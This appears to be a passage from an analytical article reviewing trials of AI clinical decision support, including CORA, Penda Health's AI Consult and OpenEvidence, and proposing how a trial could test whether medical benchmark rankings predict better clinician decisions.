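When a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues call on developers to test how citations affect how much physicians rely on a model, since physicians may take a passage about the right disease as proof of a claim the passage doesn't make.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the right-hand column covers only 48 decisions. Citations may not be the cause, since a wrong answer that is nearly right could both look well supported and tempt a doctor for other reasons. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the 11.8-point gain may come from taking a second look.

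The physicians made good use of CORA on average, but they were still less accurate than CORA alone. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so copying it every time would have given an accuracy of 87.5%. In 692 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, so always choosing correctly between them would have given 94.0%.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

These studies used written cases or exam questions, but Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a model during real visits. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check each part of the patient's record as the clinician fills it in, without the clinician having to ask a question. It returns a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

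In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits, comparing clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The error rates here are calculated from the published reductions.

| Kind of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with it | Relative reduction |
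|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

Some of the reduction in errors may reflect better notes rather than better care, because the raters saw only the record and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in it. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write it down would appear not to have asked. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

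Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behavior can also be a misleading measure of quality. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

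A later trial made patients' health the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI Consult, but the result was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

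Experts who reviewed 2,000 of these visits again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI Consult group. Better decisions may still benefit patients in ways this trial could not detect. Even a useful tool can prevent few failures when treatment already succeeds for 98% of patients, and two weeks is too short to see the benefit of treating conditions such as high blood pressure.

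Both studies also recorded how often clinicians ignored the tool. In the trial, experts considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. In the earlier study, clinicians at first left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared with their peers, and the rate fell to 20%. Reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors became clear only in this later period. The tool used GPT-4o throughout, though Penda also made it faster and adjusted its prompts during the first month.

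### Trials in which clinicians write the queries

Chanda and colleagues supplied the questions, and AI Consult runs unprompted, so neither tests what clinicians choose to ask. A trial listed in Tundra Space's *Comparing OpenEvidence and GPT-4 for Diagnostic Reasoning and Management Decisions* comes closer. According to Veeva's copy of the registration, the trial randomly assigns internists to use OpenEvidence or ChatGPT on cases from real patient encounters, and blinded graders score their answers. The physicians write their own queries, but the researchers choose the cases.

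It is also one of the few trials to compare two systems with doctors using them, but it enrolled only 41 people. Goh and colleagues calculated that they needed about 50 to detect a difference of 8 points, so a smaller difference between the two tools could easily go undetected.

In a press release, OpenEvidence describes a randomized study of 101 US physicians by the NOHARM team. One group could use any tool they liked, and they chose OpenEvidence more often than all other outside chatbots combined. The company has an obvious interest in reporting this result, which is evidence of the tool's popularity but doesn't show that the physicians who chose it made better decisions.

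### A trial of ranking transfer

Most trials compare one model with no model. Of the eight studies listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, seven used a single model, and only three measured doctors working with one. A trial that compares GPT-4 with no model can show whether using GPT-4 helps, but not whether a model with a higher MedQA score would help more. Comparing results across trials doesn't show this either, because the cases, doctors and scoring differ. For example, the two trials by Goh and colleagues got very different results with the same model.

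A direct test would randomly assign each clinician to one of several models with known benchmark scores, or to a control group with no model. The models should range from middling to excellent on MedQA, and some should rank differently on an open-ended benchmark, so that the trial could show which ranking better predicts the quality of clinicians' decisions. Clinicians with a model would all use the same chat window, with the model's name hidden, and would ask their own questions during normal work. Specialists who didn't know the assignments would judge the decisions in every group, including any important omissions.

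It is safer for each clinician to use the same model throughout a trial, though having each one try all the models in turn may seem more efficient. Clinicians learn from a model, and what they learn from one would affect their results with the next. At Penda, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, as clinicians began to avoid common mistakes.

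The trial would have to be large because doctors pass on only part of a model's advantage. Suppose a new model is right five percentage points more often than CORA. In Chanda and colleagues' data, physicians' first answers were right in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. If the new model's extra correct answers were split in the same way, about 2.6 points would fall where the doctor was already right and 2.4 where the doctor was wrong. Doctors had abandoned right answers 35.4% of the time when CORA disagreed, and had accepted its corrections 64.3% of the time. The gain in their accuracy would therefore be

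2.6 × 0.354 + 2.4 × 0.643 = 2.5 points

A trial would need about 3,400 decisions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more in practice because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. For models one point apart, the expected gain is half a point, and the trial would need about 85,000 decisions with each model. A trial could realistically compare a leading model with a middling one, but it could hardly compare the top two on a leaderboard. These figures also assume that the lead on the exam carries over in full to the questions clinicians ask.

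Penda's system would be a practical place to compare models because its developers can swap in another model. It also has a silent mode that records a model's alerts without showing them, so researchers could first check whether two models differ enough to be worth comparing. The models should run at their normal speed, because a slower model could score higher on benchmarks but help less in a clinic. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because advice is hard to use if it arrives after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient.

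The hardest choice in designing these trials is what to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more to patients, such as death. Rodman told Spichak that he doesn't think anyone expects a reference tool to necessarily affect patient outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial comparing primary care with and without a model could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospitalizations and deaths. The difference between two good models would be even smaller, so a trial testing whether benchmark rankings hold when clinicians use the models would have to rely mainly on experts' judgments of the clinicians' decisions.
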